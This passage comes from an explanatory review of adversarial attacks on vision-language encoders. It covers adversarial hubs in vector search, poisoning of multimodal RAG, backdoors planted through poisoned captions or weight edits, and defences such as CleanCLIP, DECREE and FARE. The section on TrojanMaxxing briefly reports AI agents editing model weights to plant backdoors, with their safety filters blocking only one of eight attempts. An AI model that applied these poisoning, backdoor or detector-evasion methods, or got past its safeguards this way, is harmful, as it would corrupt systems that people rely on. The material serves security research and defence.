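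Attacks did not transfer between models that differed only in whether the layer connecting the encoder to the language model first had its own training stage. Attacking eight models closely related to the target together produced strong transfer, except to the model with the extra training stage. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out the existence of transferable attacks.

The two sets of results are compatible because the attacks optimise different things. O-Attack and its predecessors search for features that many encoders associate with the target scene. A model that detects those features can produce the false description through ordinary captioning. Schaeffer's images were instead optimised to make a particular language model produce particular words, so they could exploit details of how that model processes its visual tokens. They failed to transfer between models with the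 same encoder, and also after a change in how the connecting layer was trained, which supports this explanation.

The attacks also have different goals. A transfer attack that changes a model's description needs a new image for each target scene, but it doesn't have to overcome refusal. A jailbreak does, and each of Schaeffer's images had to do so for many different requests. Hiding unsafe content from a moderation system is closer to changing a description, since the model only has to misread the image, so O-Attack's success at it does not contradict Schaeffer's results.

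No study described here separates the effect of the objective from that of the goal. Jailbreak in Pieces used an embedding objective to jailbreak two open models, but this is only weak evidence because the attack had access to the encoder those models use. A direct test would build jailbreak images with each objective on the same surrogates and try them on the same closed models.

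## What happens when a manipulated embedding enters a search index?

An altered image that someone sends to a chatbot misleads only the people who ask about it. If the image gets into a search index, it can affect many more people, because the system may compare it with anything they type.

A search index that stores an embedding for each item is often called a vector database by developers. When a user types a query, the system embeds it and returns the items whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's embedding. Anyone who can post a photo, list a product or add a file to a shared folder can put an item into such an index. A false match aimed at one phrase affects only similar searches, but a hub, which is an item whose embedding lies close to those of many unrelated queries, can affect searches for all of them. Researchers also use "poisoning" to describe inserting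 bad items into an index, although this doesn't affect the model's training.

### How one item can be nearest to many queries

In a made-up example, each embedding has four numbers. The queries "a dog", "a bridge" and "a cake" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which are at right angles to one another. The fourth number represents what images share and text lacks, which creates the modality gap. Genuine photos of a dog, a bridge and a cake have the embeddings (0.3, 0, 0, 0.95), (0, 0.3, 0, 0.95) and (0, 0, 0.3, 0.95). The attacker adds an item with the embedding (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

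| Query | Dog photo | Bridge photo | Cake photo | Added item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "a bridge" | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "a cake" | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The added item ranks first for all three queries because it is 60 degrees from each, while the genuine photos are 73 degrees from their own captions.

If all queries were at right angles to one another, an item equally close to *n* of them could have a similarity of at most 1/√*n* to each, which falls below 0.3 at twelve queries. Real captions are more alike. In a large set, their average similarity to the set's centre is about the square root of their average similarity to one another, however many captions there are. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) reports an average similarity of 0.219 between random captions in ImageBind, which predicts an average similarity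 to the centre of 0.47. The measured value was 0.454, compared with 0.311 between photos and their true captions. An image at that centre would therefore be closer to a typical query than the right photo is.

Hubs also arise without an attacker. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a cloud of random points. The squared distance between two points is on average twice the squared distance from a point to the centre of the cloud. In ten dimensions, individual distances vary so much that most points still have some neighbour closer than the centre. In hundreds of dimensions, the distances vary much less, so an item at the centre can be the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. In real text embeddings, the region around the centre is almost empty. Natural hubs are items somewhat nearer to the centre than the rest, and an attacker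 can place an item even closer to it.

### One image that came first in 21,000 searches

Zhang and colleagues collect a sample of queries *Q*, average their embeddings to get a centre *c*, and alter an image *x* so that its embedding moves towards that centre:

$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{g(q)}{\|g(q)\|},\qquad \max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,c\big)$$

This is the targeted attack described earlier, except that the target is the centre of many query embeddings rather than a single text embedding. The image can show anything, such as an advertisement.

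The main test used an index of 5,000 MS COCO photos and 25,000 captions as queries. The attacker had full access to the encoder, 100 randomly chosen captions and a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often the right photo and the hub each ranked first, averaged over 100 hubs, each tested separately.

| Encoder | Right photo, before | Right photo, after | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% |
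| OpenCLIP (vision transformer) | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet) | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% |

On ImageBind, the adversarial hub came first for 21,136 queries, while the strongest natural hub came first for 102. A hub takes up only one place in each list of results, so the right photo still appeared in the top ten for 79.8% of queries, down from 81.0%. Someone who looks through the results would usually find the right photo, but a program that uses only the first result would usually miss it.

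The attacker does not need to know exactly what people will search for, though knowing helps. Hubs built from video captions came first for 35.8% of the MS COCO queries, those built from descriptions of sounds for 10.6%, and those built from queries about birds for 4.8%. Knowing the encoder matters more. When the team prepared hubs on three of the four encoders and tested them on the remaining one, the hubs came first about 76% of the time on ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer, which are closely related, and at most 0.2% of the time on the other two. The team also tested a demonstration image-search system from Pinecone, a vector-database company, using an index of 200 bird photos. The hub reached the top five in 31.7% of searches, compared with about 2.5% for a random image.

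These indexes are small, and a larger one contains more genuine items that might lie closer to a query. Li and colleagues found that a vector placed at a single centre became less effective as they enlarged a text index from 100 documents to 100,000. Their own attack therefore divides the index into thousands of clusters and places vectors at the centre of each. On a collection of 138 million documents, the inserted vectors filled 64% of the top-ten places. But the attack usually adds 1% to the index, which would be about 1.4 million vectors here. It also writes vectors directly into the database, so the attacker doesn't have to find a document or image that produces them. Although hubs can work at scale, this result does not show that one altered image would dominate an index of that size.

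### Hubs aimed at one topic, and defences against hubs

Zhang and colleagues also built hubs for narrower groups of queries. Hubs for a single word came first in 28.6% of searches containing that word and 0.2% of other searches. Hubs for a cluster of captions with related meanings came first for 100% of the captions in the cluster and 8.6% of the rest. The researchers built each word hub from all the captions that contained the word, and probably had most of the captions in each cluster too, so these rates are weak evidence of how the hubs would perform on unseen queries. In a fairer test, they built the cluster hubs from video captions and searched with MS COCO captions that had related meanings. The hubs came first in 91.1% of those searches.

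The main defence in the study was querybank normalisation (QB-Norm), which people developed for natural hubs. It keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of items that are close to many of them. With *s* for an item's similarity to the user's query and $p_i$ for its similarity to query *i* in the bank, the new score is

$$\frac{e^{\beta s}}{\sum_i e^{\beta p_i}}$$

Suppose the bank contains the three queries from the worked example and β is 10. For "a dog", the added item's score is $e^5/(3e^5)$, or 0.33. The dog photo's score is $e^3/(e^3+1+1)$, or 0.91, so it returns to first place. QB-Norm rescales the scores only when the top-ranked item also ranks highly for queries in the bank.

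On ImageBind, QB-Norm cut the share of searches in which the general hub ranked first from 85.1% to 0%. It did little against hubs aimed at a topic. The rate fell from 28.6% to 22.9% for word hubs and from 100% to 95.3% for cluster hubs. A bank of typical queries contains few on any one topic, so these hubs don't stand out. The system also has to redo its calculations whenever someone adds an item, and a new hub escapes correction until it does. A version that runs over 100 times faster let general hubs reach the top ten in 45.2% of searches, compared with 12.2% for the full version.

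Defenders can also look for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, released by Cisco, that runs thousands of test queries and flags items that appear in the results suspiciously often. In image indexes of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs, nine of the hubs were among the ten most suspicious items, and all ten were in the top twenty. When the team planted hubs for single topics alongside 15 harmless general hubs, the general hubs filled the whole list of suspicious items. Restricting the test queries to the attacked topic revealed all the topic hubs, but a defender would have to know which topics to check.

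A scanner can also miss an attack because of the test queries it uses. Li and colleagues tried a similar method on text, drawing the test queries from the stored documents. When the malicious vectors were based on those documents, the method cut the attacker's share of top-ten places on one collection from 77.0% to 7.1%. When they were based on public collections of questions, the share fell only from 93.4% to 91.9%. Questions and documents occupy different regions of the embedding space, so test queries drawn from documents rarely came near the vectors based on questions. The Cisco scanner also drew its test queries from stored items, so it may share this weakness, although it found the hubs in its own tests.

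### When a language model answers from the retrieved images

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches an index for material related to the user's question and passes the top results to a language model, which writes the answer. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the search returns the malicious item and the item changes the answer.

Three studies measured both. In *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds one image with a false caption for each question. In *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), the index holds screenshots of document pages, and the attacker adds one page altered within 8/255. In *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses an image editor to change a detail in a relevant photo, such as the colour of an object or the words on a sign, and adds one such photo per question. This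 method does not attack the embedding.

| Test | Index size | Models the attacker can access | Malicious item retrieved | Effect on the answer once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, MultimodalQA | At most 229 items | None | 36.0% | About 62% |
| Same | Same | Retriever (CLIP) | 88.8% | About 64% |
| Shereen and colleagues, one question, CLIP | 1,000 pages | All | 100% | Similarity 0.89–1.00 |
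| Same, any question, CLIP | Same | All | 90–98% | Similarity 0.96–1.00 |
| Same, any question, GME | Same | All | 0% | Similarity 0.99–1.00 |
| Liang and colleagues, three retrievers | 30,000 photos | None | 67–84% | 68–73% |

The last column uses different measures. Shereen and colleagues report how similar the answer is to the one the attacker wanted, with 1 for an exact copy. The percentages are the share of answers that matched the attacker's. For Ha and colleagues, these are the overall success rates, 22.4% and 56.8%, divided by the retrieval rates, which assumes that the model gives the false answer only when the false item is retrieved. On that assumption, optimising the image for CLIP made it much more likely to be retrieved, but hardly more likely to produce the false answer once retrieved.

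The search can return a manipulated item almost every time without the model usually giving the attacker's answer. On WebQA, a second set of questions, the search returned the optimised item 99.8% of the time, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 23.0% of the time. The model received two items per question here, and Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine one helped it avoid the attacker's answer. That can explain only part of the result, because the search returned just 10.9% of the genuine items.

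The distinction between the two conditions is clearer in the same study's attacks on all questions at once. With access to the retriever alone, the attacker added five items that pushed every genuine item out of the WebQA results, yet the share of correct answers fell only from 26.0% to 13.4%. With access to every model, the attacker added one item, and correct answers fell to 0.4% even though the search still returned 44.9% of the genuine items. The attacker optimised these images for all the questions in the task, so the test does not show how well they would work on new questions.

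In tests by Shereen and colleagues, GME and ColPali, two newer encoders suited to document pages, never ranked the page built for all questions first. When the team gave the page directly to the language model in the GME tests, it nearly always controlled the answer. CLIP ranked such a page first for at least 90% of held-out questions. The team notes that CLIP has a clear modality gap between text and images, while the other two have very little. Other results fit the idea that this gap helps the attack. When Zhang and colleagues searched for images with images, which involves no such gap, the ImageBind hub came first in only 5.5% of searches. Li and colleagues found that vectors based on public questions did poorly on four of 14 text collections, and in all four the questions and documents nearly overlapped. A hub seems to need queries that lie apart from the genuine items, though none of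 these studies varied only the gap.

The studies' results on transfer between models also seem to conflict. Pages that Shereen and colleagues built on other models were never retrieved, while images that Ha and colleagues built on CLIP still worked on OpenCLIP and SigLIP. The difference probably comes from the starting images. Shereen's team started with pages unrelated to any question, so retrieval depended entirely on the perturbation. Ha's team started with generated pictures that already suited the question, so a different encoder would also match them to it.

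Vis-Poison relies on relevance alone, so it needs no access to the models. When the encoder compared text and images directly, the attack's overall success rate on the 30,000-photo MS COCO index was 46–61% with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With CLIP, the retrieval rate fell from 88.7% to 66.8% as the index grew from 1,000 to 30,000 photos. The indexes contained everyday photos, while many of the questions concerned specific things such as a species of bird, so the edited photos probably had few close competitors. The rates also exclude the 27% of cases in which the editing failed.

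Liang and colleagues also asked each model the questions without any images. On questions the models answered correctly this way, the edited photo changed the answer to the attacker's 62.4% of the time on average. Giving the models three retrieved images instead of one lowered the photo's effect on answers only from 70.6% to 63.1%. A forgery detector flagged 3.9% of the edited photos. A check of their automatically written captions flagged only 22.8%, because a caption seldom mentions the detail the attacker changed.

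## Can false associations be built in during training?

The attacks described so far exploit what the encoder has already learned, without changing the model's weights. An attacker with access to the training data or the finished weights can change what the encoder has learned. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 11 concern attacks on training.

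Contrastive training is vulnerable to poisoning because it uses captioned images from the web that nobody has checked by hand, and anyone who posts a captioned image may be adding to the next training set.

### What a mismatched pair does to the loss

The contrastive loss treats any caption paired with an image as correct. In the earlier example, the dog photo's true caption had a share of 0.71 and a penalty of 0.35. If an attacker supplies the same photo with the caption "a bridge", the loss uses that caption's share instead, which is 1.0 / 28.5, or 0.035, and the penalty is 3.35. The next training step pulls the photo towards "a bridge" and pushes it away from "a dog".

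The false pair also pulls harder than the true one. If *p* is the caption's share and τ the temperature, the image's penalty pulls the pair together with a strength of

$$\frac{1-p}{\tau}$$

This is about 2.9 for the true caption and 9.6 for the false one. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, they are 0.005 and 100. A pair that the encoder already matches correctly then has almost no effect on the weights, while a false pair has nearly the largest effect possible. Real batches are much larger and messier, but the same imbalance probably helps explain why a few false pairs can matter among millions of true ones.

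Training can also lower the loss by moving the caption's embedding towards the photo's, which doesn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, avoided this by pairing the photo with several different captions about the target. Moving one photo's embedding is simpler than moving those of many captions, so training tends to move the photo's.

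To create a backdoor, the attacker adds the same trigger to many different photos and gives them all captions about the target. The photos have little in common except the trigger, so the encoder learns to associate it with the target. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes the result as a shortcut that moves any image with the trigger towards the target's text, whatever else the image shows, while other images behave normally. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), such an attack changes the geometry of the embedding space as well as the boundaries between labels.

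### Three pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained open-source versions of CLIP on 3 million captioned images from the web, mixing in a few images with false captions. They first tried to make the model give one particular photo a wrong label, chosen in advance from 1,000 possible labels. Three images with false captions were enough to do this 40% of the time. In a collection of 15 million images, 15 with false captions worked 20% of the time.

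A backdoor has to work on any image, so it takes more false pairs than an attack on a single image. With 300 false pairs, or 0.01% of the data, images carrying a trigger that covered about 0.5% of their area received the attacker's label about half the time. Two photos with the trigger had a typical similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for two photos without it. The trigger therefore gathered unrelated images into one cluster, but the attacker's label was probably not always the nearest label to it. None of the poisoned models did measurably worse on ordinary images.

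The number of false pairs mattered more than their share of the data. With 300 false pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pairs but weakened in larger sets, where the false pairs were more diluted. The tests stopped far short of the 400 million pairs used to train CLIP, so they do not show how many false pairs an attack on a dataset that size would need.

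Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked sometimes at 5 million and every time at 30 million. These are tiny models by current standards, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) found the same trend in text-only agents of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present.

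### Filtering pairs and repairing the encoder

Carlini and Terzis called for automatic filters, since checking every pair by hand would defeat the purpose of using web data. Developers already remove duplicates and obvious errors, but they did not design those steps to stop an attacker. A security filter might score how well each image matches its caption and discard the worst pairs. Other defences change the training. RoCLIP matches images with different captions during training, and SafeCLIP trains in stages according to how risky each pair looks.

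Someone who downloads a finished encoder cannot do any of this, but can try to repair it. The best-known method, CleanCLIP, trains the image and text encoders further on clean pairs. It also trains each encoder to produce similar embeddings for an input and a randomly altered copy of it, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target caption.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (*BadCLIP*, 2023) tested CleanCLIP against several older attacks and one of their own. They further trained OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target label. They then tried to repair the model with CleanCLIP, using 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows how often the model labelled images containing the trigger as "banana".

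| Attack | No repair | Ordinary further training | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a fixed patch) | 96.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 97.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| SSBA (a different faint pattern per image) | 50.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| TrojVQA (designed for question answering) | 98.2% | 84.5% | 44.3% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% |

CleanCLIP removed most of the effect of the older attacks but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by four to six points. It had almost no effect on BadCLIP.

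### What BadCLIP adds

The older attacks use a trigger that the encoder doesn't initially associate with bananas, so training has to change the weights substantially to create the link. In BadCLIP, the attacker first optimises a small patch on the clean encoder so that images carrying it lie closer in embedding space to descriptions of bananas and real banana photos. This is an embedding attack with one patch for all images, and the poisoned training then only has to strengthen a partial link.

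Placing patched images close to the target text keeps the change to the weights small, and placing them close to real photos makes the backdoor harder to unlearn, because clean training on bananas no longer contradicts it. Liang and colleagues tested the two parts separately. After CleanCLIP, the attack still succeeded 74.5% of the time with a patch optimised only towards the text, 65.2% with one optimised only towards the photos, and 87.6% with both. Choosing the poisoned images more carefully added the remaining two percentage points.

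BadCLIP also works when a developer trains a new classifier on the encoder's embeddings of ordinary labelled photos. In this setting, it succeeded 99.1% of the time, while the older attacks succeeded less than 0.2% of the time. CleanCLIP lowered BadCLIP's rate to 66.4%. The modality gap probably explains why the older attacks failed. They move an image's embedding towards that of the words "a photo of a banana", but a classifier trained only on photos has never learned to label the region where text embeddings lie. Carlini and Terzis had already noticed that a backdoor could work in zero-shot classification but fail with a newly trained classifier.

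Filtering did not stop BadCLIP either. The team used a method called ABL to remove the 2,000 most suspicious pairs, then trained on the rest. BadCLIP still succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the fixed patch and 25.4% for SSBA. BadCLIP's poisoned pairs looked more like clean ones, so the filter missed more of them.

A defender can also test whether an encoder has a backdoor. DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes many different images produce nearly the same embedding. A backdoored encoder usually needs only a small pattern, because it has learned to react strongly to its trigger. DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern's size is below 0.1 of the largest possible. The clean CLIP encoder scored 0.167 and four encoders with older backdoors scored between 0.017 and 0.054, but the BadCLIP encoder scored 0.136 and was not flagged. A higher threshold might have caught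 it, at the risk of flagging clean encoders too.

A separate attack by Bai, Gao and colleagues, also called *BadCLIP* (2023), plants its backdoor through learned prompts. It evaded Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for an unusually small trigger for each label. Pruning the neurons most sensitive to changes in the input could not remove the backdoor without harming accuracy.

### Successors to CleanCLIP

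An attacker can get past CleanCLIP without optimising the trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that CleanCLIP works well against patches of random noise but mostly fails against patches with a regular structure, such as stripes. After the repair, images with a structured trigger still formed a separate cluster in the embedding space. CleanCLIP's good results against older attacks therefore depended partly on the kind of trigger used in those tests. The paper proposes a different repair, PAR, for structured triggers. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proposes a form of further training that needs less computation and applies it to both visible and invisible triggers.

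In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested a successor to BadCLIP against nineteen defences, including RoCLIP, SafeCLIP, CleanCLIP, a later version called CleanerCLIP, and DECREE. They report that with 0.3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 99.9% of the time against all of them, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 0.8%. In physical tests, the attack succeeded 65.0% of the time.

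*BadCLIP++* addresses two weaknesses of earlier poisoning attacks. Replacing a caption outright creates an obvious mismatch with the image that a filter can find, so this attack keeps the original caption and inserts the target into it. Further training on clean data tends to erase a backdoor, so the attack also steers the weights to a region where small changes hardly affect the backdoor. Because steering the weights requires control of the training run, the result is most worrying for people who download an encoder from an unknown publisher. It is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do by only posting pictures online.

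### Shadowcast: pairs that look right

A person checking the data would notice a dog captioned "a bridge". Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, made poisoned pairs in which the image and the caption agree. One of their tests concerned two dashboard warning lights. The poisoned photo shows a low-fuel light, and so does its caption, but a faint perturbation gives the photo nearly the same embedding as a photo of a check-engine light. With *F* for the image encoder, $x_d$ for the fuel-light photo and $x_o$ for the engine-light photo, the poisoned image $x_p$ minimises

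$$\|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|\quad\text{with}\quad\|x_p-x_d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

During training, the language model receives the embedding of an engine light image with text about fuel and learns to connect the two. A driver who later uploads an unaltered photo of an engine light gets an answer about fuel. The attack has no trigger, so it affects people who have never seen a manipulated image.

Xu and colleagues targeted a later stage of training than the attacks on CLIP, poisoning the data used to teach LLaVA-1.5 to answer questions. The image encoder stays frozen during this stage, so the attacker knows exactly where each poisoned image will lie in the embedding space, unlike in contrastive training, where both encoders are still changing.

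Adding 50 poisoned examples (about 1.4%) to a clean training set of 3,500 made the model mistake one US president for another in over 95% of new photos, and the engine light for the fuel light in over 80%. An attempt succeeded if the answer named the false subject and not the true one. The model's scores on two general tests of visual question answering hardly changed. Shadowcast needs to poison a much larger share of the data than Carlini and Terzis did, and a training set this small is much easier to inspect.

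The team also taught the model false claims, such as that junk food is nutritious and that playing video games is good for physical health. LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already made the video game claim for about half of the test photos, so a success rate above that level is only partly due to the attack.

Poisoned images made using two other vision-language models had a weaker effect on LLaVA-1.5 but usually still worked. Random cropping and resizing during training did not stop the attack, and compressing the images beforehand stopped it in only one of four tasks. Xu and colleagues tested no defence designed against poisoning and list this as a limitation. A filter that compares images with captions could in principle catch such pairs if it used the encoder that the attacker had targeted, since that encoder represents the photo as an engine light. A filter built on a different encoder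 might represent the photo as what a person sees, which matches the caption, and let the pair through. Even with the targeted encoder, the filter might detect little mismatch when the two subjects are as similar as two warning lights.

Shadowcast also works only between the subjects the attacker prepares. In a comparison in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), it made the model identify dogs as cats 86.0% of the time when the poisoned examples and test photos all concerned golden retrievers, but only 3.4% of the time with assorted photos.

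### One backdoored encoder, many chatbots

Liu and Zhang's BadVision attack moved the backdoor into the image encoder. Chatbots such as LLaVA use a frozen public encoder, so they inherit any backdoor hidden in it. Li and colleagues group BadVision with attacks that corrupt one kind of input and let the error spread.

Poisoned captions are a poor tool for this purpose. When Liu and Zhang applied the methods of Carlini and Terzis and of BadCLIP to one version of CLIP, the trigger raised the similarity to a chosen target image only from 0.23 to 0.27 and 0.24. A caption such as "a photo of a banana" leaves out the background, colours and layout, and a chatbot needs those details to describe a scene. BadVision therefore changes the encoder's weights directly. With *f* for the original encoder, *f′* for the backdoored one, Δ for the trigger and $x_t$ for the target image, training minimises

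$$-\cos\big(f'(x+\Delta),f(x_t)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)$$

The first term moves the embedding of every image with the trigger close to the target, and the second keeps the embeddings of ordinary images where they were. The trigger is a single faint perturbation within 8/255, which the attacker first optimises on the clean encoder, as in BadCLIP.

On MSCOCO photos, the trigger raised similarity to the target from 0.29 to 0.85, and every caption that LLaVA-1.5 wrote mentioned the target's main subject. Without a backdoor, the same kind of perturbation reached a similarity of 0.55 and succeeded 21% of the time, so a perturbation that has to work on every image is a weak attack unless the model has a backdoor.

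The trigger also causes errors in tasks other than captioning. Across eight tests of captioning, question answering and hallucinated objects, it cut LLaVA's scores by 77.6% on average, while scores on ordinary images fell by 1.4 points. With the trigger, LLaVA still answered about 35% of questions correctly on two of the tests, but many of the questions were yes-or-no, and on these it did little better than guessing. Its accuracy on open questions was 14.7%.

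The backdoor carried over from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA to the 13-billion-parameter version with no further work and no drop in success rate, because both use the same encoder. BadVision also succeeded on 98–99% of images with MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder that the team backdoored separately. Any chatbot that keeps a backdoored encoder frozen should inherit the backdoor, but only these three were tested. Training the encoder further might weaken the backdoor.

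DECREE again failed to detect BadVision, although it detected BadEncoder, an older method of backdooring encoders, in both types of encoder. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, but the BadVision encoders scored 0.220 and 0.498, close to the scores of clean encoders. DECREE relies on a backdoored encoder being unusually sensitive to many small patterns, not just to its own trigger. Liu and Zhang added a third term to the training objective that removes this side effect, so the encoder responds normally to everything except the trigger.

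### Backdoors without training

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in open vision-language models by editing the weights directly, without poisoned data or training. A faint trigger then caused image-screening models to rate unsafe images as safe in 93–100% of cases, and document-reading models to give a preset answer in 78–100%. The models' performance on ordinary images barely changed.

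Filtering training data cannot prevent this, because the attack uses no training data. The safety filters on the agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, blocked one of the eight attempts. Dabholkar and colleagues also tried quantising the weights, which sometimes disables backdoors. In one case it removed the backdoor and left 98% of the ordinary ratings unchanged, but more often it either left the backdoor working or badly damaged the model's normal answers.

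Inspecting the weights worked better. An agent that could read the weights, but could not run the model or compare it with a clean copy, flagged every edited model and no clean ones. The edits appeared as abrupt irregularities in a few layers, and some of the altered weights pointed directly at words such as "Safe". The test covered only seven edited models, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well such audits work in general. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted similar backdoors in text-only agents by editing fewer than ten neurons. Audit tools built by agents caught 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones.

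## Which defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and much of an adversarial perturbation is fine detail. Zhang, Jha and colleagues therefore tried compressing their altered photos before embedding them. The share that matched the attacker's label fell from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and from 100% to 27% on AudioCLIP.

The team built the first photos without considering compression. They then added a smooth approximation of JPEG to the attack, so that its gradients accounted for compression, and built new photos within the same budget of 16/255. After compression, 88% of the new photos fooled ImageBind and 94% fooled AudioCLIP.

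Compression did weaken the attack's matches. On ImageBind, the new photos had an average similarity of 0.40 to the target after compression, compared with 0.77 for the original attack without compression. A similarity of 0.40 was still enough to change a label, since it is above the organic alignment of 0.29. Compression may protect image generators somewhat better, because they need closer matches than classifiers do, but the team tested only classification.

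An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. BadVision is an example because its training included a term that hid it from the DECREE detector. Adaptive attacks are the proper test of a defence because defenders can seldom keep one secret for long, and attackers can easily guess a standard step such as JPEG compression.

Attacks tailored to a defence are also hard to run correctly. A gradient attack can fail because no effective perturbation exists within the budget, or because the defence obscures the gradient, for instance by rounding numbers or adding randomness. Researchers call the second problem obfuscated gradients and have several ways around it. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence normally but replaces it with a simple approximation when computing the gradient. Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over many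 random draws. Square Attack, the random search behind the query-based attack on Titan, uses no gradients at all. If it beats a gradient attack that has far more information, the gradient is probably misleading.

### Training the encoder on attacked images

The most direct defence is to attack the encoder during training and adjust its weights until the attacks stop working. TeCoA, an early version for CLIP, uses labelled ImageNet photos. With $t_y$ for the embedding of the true label and $t_k$ for those of all the labels, it minimises

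$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_k)}}$$

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with this loss. It uses only ImageNet's labels, so training can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also depends only on the angles between embeddings, so training can change their lengths, which matter to chatbots such as LLaVA.

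Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or text. With $f_0$ for the original encoder and *f* for the new one, it minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|^2$$

FARE's loss is small only if the new encoder gives every slightly altered version of an image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered image. The unaltered image is itself one of the versions covered, so its embedding stays nearly the same too. A developer can therefore replace a chatbot's encoder without changing the projection layer or the language model, because both still receive the kind of input they were trained on. FARE training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

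The team tested the encoders on 13 image datasets that it had not used for training, and also inside LLaVA-1.5 on the task of captioning MSCOCO photos. The attacker had full access to the robust encoder and, for LLaVA, to the rest of the model. FARE adds no separate step that could hide the gradient, so these tests are adaptive.

| Encoder (budget in training) | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | Captioning score, unaltered | Captioning score, 4/255 |
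|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it reduces performance on ordinary images less. Under attack, the two perform similarly at classification, and FARE is somewhat better at captioning.

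Robust encoders did best against attackers who wanted the model to write an exact sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write six chosen sentences, on 25 images each, with 10,000 optimisation steps per image. Every attempt succeeded with the original CLIP, but none did with FARE trained at 4/255 when perturbations were limited to 4/255. The attack was much less successful with only 500 steps, so a weaker test would have made an undefended model look safer than it was.

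Some losses are much larger than the averages in the table suggest. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos in ten categories, FARE trained at 4/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 62.6% to 18.3%, not far above guessing. On aircraft types, accuracy fell from 31.8% to 22.0%. LLaVA's average score on POPE, the test of invented objects, fell from 84.5 to 76.3. Zhang, Jha and colleagues had predicted that this kind of training would significantly harm multi-modal encoders, especially on tasks requiring fine distinctions. FARE does better on average than they predicted, but the aircraft result fits their prediction.

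One of the 13 collections, PCAM, also inflates the average robust accuracy. It has only two categories, and FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on its unaltered images and 50.2% on attacked ones, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE's average robust accuracy at 4/255 is 31.0% instead of 32.4%.

### LORE, and what happens at larger budgets

Training with a large budget can pull the embeddings of ordinary images away from their original positions, particularly in the early stages. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, add a limit on this drift. LORE minimises almost the same loss as FARE, subject to

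$$\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|^2\le\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|^2$$

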